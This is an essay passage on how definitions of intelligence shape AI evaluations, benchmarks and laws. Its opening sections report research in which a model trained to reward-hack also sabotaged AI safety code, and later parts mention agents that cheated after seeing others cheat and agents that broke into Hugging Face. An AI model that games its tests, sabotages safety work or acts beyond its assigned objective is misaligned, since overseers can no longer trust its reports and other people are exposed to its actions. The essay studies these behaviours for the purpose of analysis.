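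The original experiment trained models to write insecure code, which no company does. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic used for its actual models. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. When asked to work on software for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. If the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

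The effect has since become a standard concern. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk assessment from February 2026, added an experiment on emergent misalignment to its tests of strategic deception. In August 2026 Anthropic published further research, mentioned by Faisal and InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

### Can the optimization account absorb this?

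After the extra training, GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers about four times out of five, even to questions chosen to bring the effect out. This is closer to what Hägele and colleagues describe, a tendency that appears in one attempt and not in the next, than to the steady pursuit of a goal. A defender of the optimization account could reply that the training gave the model a new goal, such as harming people, which it pursued wherever it could. The orthogonality thesis allows a capable system to have such a goal. But an agent that consistently pursued it would have given harmful answers more often or, if it was clever, concealed the goal altogether.

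The security-class comparison is a harder problem for a definition that scores systems only by results. Both models wrote the same kind of code, so they would get the same score on the task they had trained for. Their training examples differed in what they implied about the assistant who wrote the code. Someone who knew only the objective and how well each model met it could not have predicted which of the two would turn hostile.

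The optimization-power account does better if the optimizer is gradient descent rather than the model, as in Google's case. Training has to change the model in some way that makes flawed code more likely. It could teach the model a special rule for code or shift the character the model plays in general, and the second change may be easier to reach if the model has already learned that character from earlier training text. This explanation agrees with what Wang and colleagues found inside the models. But it requires knowing what the model had learned beforehand, which is essential to the developmental account and missing from optimization-power definitions.

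A developer whose model has started to cheat on its training tasks can therefore use the two accounts to answer different questions. The optimization account predicts that penalizing visible signs of cheating will reduce those signs but may increase the cheating itself. The developmental account predicts that the habit may spread to unrelated work, and that the wording of the training prompts can affect how far it spreads.

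## How definitions shape tests and rules

A developer can switch between definitions of intelligence from one problem to the next, but people who design a benchmark or draft a law have to commit to one. Benchmark designers must decide whether to combine different abilities into one score, and people drafting a law must decide whether a rule should depend on what a system can do or on where someone uses it.

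### Realists and pluralists at work

Oldenburg and colleagues think researchers often make these choices without noticing the view of intelligence behind them. As they describe it, realists hold that a single computational process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims.

Realists use benchmarks that pool results from many fields, such as BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Pluralists prefer a separate test for each ability. FANToM, for example, tests whether a model can keep track of what each person in a conversation knows.

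Realists and pluralists also interpret failures differently. When GPT-4 planned badly, researchers at Microsoft described planning as a missing component that further training might supply. Mitchell and other pluralists tend to see such failures as signs that language models work by matching statistical patterns, and that more training won't give them understanding. On planning, the evidence has favoured the realists, since agents now plan and finish long software projects. But developers achieved this partly by training models on long tasks, so a pluralist can say they added another separate ability.

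Oldenburg and colleagues associate realists with fear of a superintelligence and the search for alignment methods that work everywhere. They associate pluralists with concern about harms in particular fields, such as biased software in criminal justice, and with safeguards designed for each field. Realists therefore tend to favour licensing by general capability, while pluralists tend to favour separate rules for each application.

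The link between realism and fear of superintelligence is the weakest part of the scheme. Oldenburg and colleagues say that, on realist assumptions, capable systems will "necessarily develop coherent goal structures," but a common scale of ability implies nothing about goals. Pluralists have no special reason to be calm about catastrophe, because a model that was superb at hacking and mediocre at everything else could cause one. Carlsmith names particular skills in his argument, as a pluralist would, and it still ends with humanity losing control.

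The evidence for the two camps comes from examples in published work, not a survey. Oldenburg and colleagues provide a table of eight features for identifying a researcher's position, with a middle column for mixed views. They accept that someone may believe in one universal process but still test each field separately because no universal test is practical yet. Most of the profession could easily fall in the middle column. Surveying researchers on all eight features could show whether their answers are correlated. If a person's view of intelligence hardly predicted which regulations they preferred, the classification would still be a useful vocabulary, but it wouldn't explain the disagreements.

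### Adding abilities into a verdict

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Legg coined the term in 2001, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. In 2023 he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make it measurable. Their paper, *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), reviewed nine definitions and concluded that a good one should concern capabilities, not the processes behind them. It should also cover mental tasks that people value in real life, without requiring a robot body or actual deployment. Like the optimization-power definitions, the paper's own definition ignores how a system works inside, but it measures skill at human tasks instead of how well a system achieves goals.

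Morris and colleagues assign a system a level by comparing it, on most cognitive tasks, with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare its English writing only with that of people literate and fluent in English. A system at the 50th percentile is "Competent", one at the 90th is "Expert", and one at the 99th is "Virtuoso". A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They placed the language models of September 2023 at "Emerging", one step below Competent, although those models already wrote short essays competently.

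Applying the rule requires a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues left to future benchmarks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also propose levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, they objected that the earlier scheme treats every system as either narrow or general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and the total is the "AGI Score".

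| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Speed and storing new memories are each worth ten points. GPT-5 lost seven points on speed, where one test is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and all ten on storing new memories.

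Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten results. They also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its worst parts. The lowest of the ten results fits that comparison better than their sum does, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero if judged by their lowest result.

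They also think workarounds, such as giving a model a huge amount of text to reread because it can't remember anything between sessions, create an illusion of generality. Morris and colleagues' emphasis on capabilities implies instead that a workaround that gets the task done is as good as the real thing. For threat models, counting workarounds as real capabilities is usually safer. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning helped triple its ARC-AGI-3 score, and a hacking agent could benefit from the same kind of workaround.

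*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), with Legg again among the authors, uses its own list of ten faculties, including attention and social cognition. It compares a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and reports a profile of percentiles instead of a single total.

Suppose a system outperforms 95% of skilled adults at six of ten abilities but is helpless at the other four. If the ten abilities stand for all cognitive tasks, six counts as "most", so the system is an Expert AGI under Morris and colleagues' rule. Its AGI Score is 60%, three points above GPT-5's. Burnell and colleagues would report significant weaknesses in four areas and expect the system to struggle with some ordinary tasks. Only their profile shows which four abilities are missing, which matters for risk because a system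 that can't plan is much less worrying than one that can't hear.

Adding abilities makes most sense if they rise and fall together. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that, on one set of four benchmarks, they now do so less than before. A single component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after models that reason at length before answering arrived. The second component's share grew from about 6% to about 36%. Four benchmarks are a small sample, but the change shows that a common factor found in one generation of models may be much weaker in the next.

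The audit of AGI definitions in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies another problem with Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The definition leaves out autonomous action and doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. Two systems could therefore both score 100% even if one only responds to prompts and the other runs for weeks on its own. Most arguments about loss of control concern the second kind of system.

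### Testing for one harm at a time

Hendrycks and colleagues also name types of AI that could arrive before AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks. If such systems can come first, the AGI Score is a poor way to warn of them.

Dangerous-capability evaluations start with a potential harm. Evaluators describe how it could be brought about, identify the steps a model could make easier, and test the model on those steps. Developers decide in advance what level of performance will require them to act, and publish these thresholds in safety frameworks.

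For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

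OpenAI begins with automatic evaluations that approximate the real ability, such as questions about laboratory problems. If the results suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, OpenAI can investigate further with experts or more realistic trials. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the decision.

OpenAI can release a model that reaches High if it judges the model's safeguards sufficient. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development. It can release a model that stays below High without the safeguards that High requires. A result below High means only that the testers did not find the ability with the tools, time and prompts they used. The model may still be harmful, and someone may find the ability later with better software.

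Companies also have less incentive to get high scores on tests of dangerous skills than on ordinary benchmarks. A high mathematics score impresses customers, but a high score on a test of bioweapons skill brings extra work and delay, so a company gains by not trying very hard to get one. Outside testers are therefore more valuable for tests of dangerous skills than for ordinary benchmarks.

### Why capability tests miss propensity

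Evaluators test whether a model can attack a network by telling it to attack one. They may give it hacking tools, let it try many times, and use a version without refusal training. Each step improves the capability estimate but removes evidence about what the model would do without being asked to attack.

Propensity also needs far more data. One successful break-in proves that a model is capable of it, but a thousand harmless runs do not prove good behaviour. If an agent does something destructive once in 10,000 runs, the chance that a test of 1,000 runs finds nothing is:

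0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The agent would pass the test nine times out of ten. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it would do something destructive about a hundred times a day. This calculation assumes that the test resembles normal use and that the agent can't tell them apart.

Burnell and colleagues explicitly leave propensities out of their framework and call for separate tools to measure them. They list willingness to take risks and alignment with human values among the properties that affect safety. They also want testers to examine the whole system, including its tools, and concede that a model then counts as more intelligent when someone gives it better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This is mostly a problem of wording for capability, but it could be more serious for propensity, since Vaid's experiments showed that agents that rarely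 cheated alone cheated more after seeing a teammate do it.

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

These tests all depend on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP; Li et al., 2024) consists of several thousand multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, but the property of interest is a model's ability to help somebody build a weapon.

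An evaluator can check the connection by comparing the contents of the test with the work itself. Making a pathogen requires obtaining materials, handling living cultures and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong, and multiple-choice questions cover little of this. Li and colleagues also rightly kept the most sensitive information out of the questions, so the test covers knowledge close to the dangerous kind. The evaluator can also check for shortcuts, since a model might recognize a question from its training data or guess the answer from how the options are worded.

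The most convincing check on a WMDP score is whether it predicts how much a model helps people. Researchers could give one group of novices a high-scoring model, another a low-scoring one and a third only a search engine, then compare how well they carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. If the groups did equally well, a high score would be weak evidence of danger. A low score is more informative, because a model that knows almost none of the relevant science probably can't help much, unless it has a search tool.

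Some tests fail this last check completely. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes research that ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires designed for people and by their behaviour on corresponding tasks. The rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. A developer who used the questionnaire to pick the least sexist model would have tended to pick one that behaved worse. Repeating the questionnaire wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because a test can give consistent scores while measuring the wrong thing.

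In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) thinks AI evaluation needs firmer foundations than separate benchmarks. He proposes combining the mathematics of measurement with metrology (the science of units and standards) and psychologists' methods for measuring what they can't observe directly. AI is hard to measure because it changes with further training, behaves differently in different settings and has many overlapping attributes.

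One part of the proposal, the representational theory of measurement, concerns when numbers are justified at all. A score f represents a relation such as "at least as capable as" only if it preserves the relation:

A is at least as capable as B exactly when f(A) ≥ f(B)

Defining "more capable" as "better on most tests" can fail to produce a ranking, even when every test is perfect. Suppose three models are tested on hacking, persuasion and biology. Model A beats B at hacking and persuasion, B beats C at hacking and biology, and C beats A at biology and persuasion. Then A is more capable than B, B than C, and C than A. No set of overall scores can match that order, so an evaluator who wants a single ranking has to define "more capable" differently, for example by weighting the tests.

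Even when systems can be ranked, the differences and ratios between their scores may mean nothing. GPT-5's AGI Score is about twice GPT-4's, but it scores 12 points to GPT-4's 11 on knowledge and speed, and 17 to 0 on reasoning, vision and hearing. Calling GPT-5 "twice as intelligent" would therefore reflect how the score weights these abilities. Perrier raises a practical concern, which is that engineers who calculate accident risk rely on quantities they can meaningfully multiply and compare. A regulator who used benchmark percentages in such a calculation would get a precise answer with no clear meaning.

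Perrier's paper outlines a programme but doesn't yet provide a usable scale for any dangerous ability. Some of what he wants may be impossible, and he says that proving this for a particular property would be useful. Meanwhile, evaluators can apply the paper's simplest lesson by reporting what a model did under stated conditions and being cautious about adding the results together.

### Whose abilities count

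Better mathematics can't settle which abilities belong on the list. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argue that definitions of AGI present political and social choices as technical ones. In their view, intelligence has never been a neutral measurement, and people have long used it to decide whose abilities deserve respect. They want the people AI affects to help decide what it should be able to do, and they doubt that a single definition could serve everyone.

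OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition gives little weight to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own parents, however much skill it takes. Morris and colleagues similarly complain that it gives little weight to artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, and they ask for tasks with social and artistic value as well. But somebody still has to decide whose values to use. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Attard-Frost, who openly accepts this and defines intelligence itself as "value-dependent cognitive performance."

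The same criticism applies to Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult". They admit that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and that other weights could be reasonable.

A defender of these tests can agree that values determine what people measure and still insist that the results are facts. The decision to test whether a model can explain how to culture a virus reflects a wish to prevent epidemics, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's politics. People with very different ideas about intelligence can share that wish. They can also check each other's results, which they couldn't do if measurements only expressed values.

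This reply works better for dangerous-capability evaluations than for AGI, because calling a machine "AGI" sounds like reporting a discovery about it, when much of the term's meaning depends on which tasks people chose. Choosing which harms to test for is also political. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks and said it would handle the risk by other means. Someone who worries mainly about elections could reasonably object, and measuring a model could not settle the disagreement.

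### The European Union's two methods

The EU's AI Act uses different methods for different parts of the problem. One part sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A hospital that uses a language model to write its newsletter therefore has few obligations, but it would have many if it used the same model to rank emergency patients. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the Act as an example of pluralist regulation, and this part fits their description well.

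The Act also regulates general-purpose models, whatever anyone uses them for. A model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of adjustable values in a model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six. For 200 billion values and 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

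6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This model would exceed the threshold, but a model half its size trained on the same text would not. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The presumption rests on the realist assumption that more computation produces more general ability, and that more general ability brings more danger. The first part has decent support, since Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found AI systems' abilities closely correlated with the computation used in training. The second is less secure, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that training for persuasion made more difference to persuasiveness than using a larger model did. The threshold also ignores the computation a model uses while it runs, which has become a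 major source of ability. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate the figure before the model exists and can be tested.

The computation threshold only determines which developers must do the more informative tests, which are closer to dangerous-capability evaluations. Once a model exceeds the threshold, the law requires its developer to test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

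The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Under that proposal, the duties for uses such as hiring could start as late as December 2027.

### "Super Intelligence" in the United States

The US government chose a capability test instead of a computation threshold. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), a June 2026 executive order directed several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process that determines which models are "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency makes the final decision. Fortune (2026) reports that the government can then examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if their developers agree.

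Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train their models for it. It also prevents outside researchers from checking its construct validity, so the public can't know whether a model that scores below the threshold lacks dangerous abilities or merely does badly on the agency's questions.

In September 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14434 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new official documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the change the start of an "era of Super Intelligence". But the order gave the new term the same legal definition as the old one. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts remain unchanged, and that federal law covers the same technologies as before.

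That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives". It sets no minimum level of skill, so even a spam filter now counts as Super Intelligence under the order. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" in Bostrom's far more demanding sense. The difference could matter in legislation. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would cover spam filters if it used the order's definition, but might not cover any product now on sale if it used Bostrom's.

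Other officials have kept the older usage. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep calling the technology artificial intelligence. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use the new term only for a frontier language model close to real superintelligence. Even federal agencies mix the two terms. Giella found a State Department page that describes a programme as an effort on Super Intelligence, then refers to the technology as "AI" four times. Wiley warns that companies may face a growing mismatch between federal documents and the state laws and industry standards that still use "AI".

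The legal definition may change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new one to Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The phrase "human-defined objectives" deserves close attention in any revision. A court would probably read it broadly, since people start every current system with some objective. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had a human-defined objective, to do well on a test, but no human had told them to break into another company. A definition that mentions only the objectives people set describes how designers intend AI systems to work, but loss of control begins when a system pursues something else.
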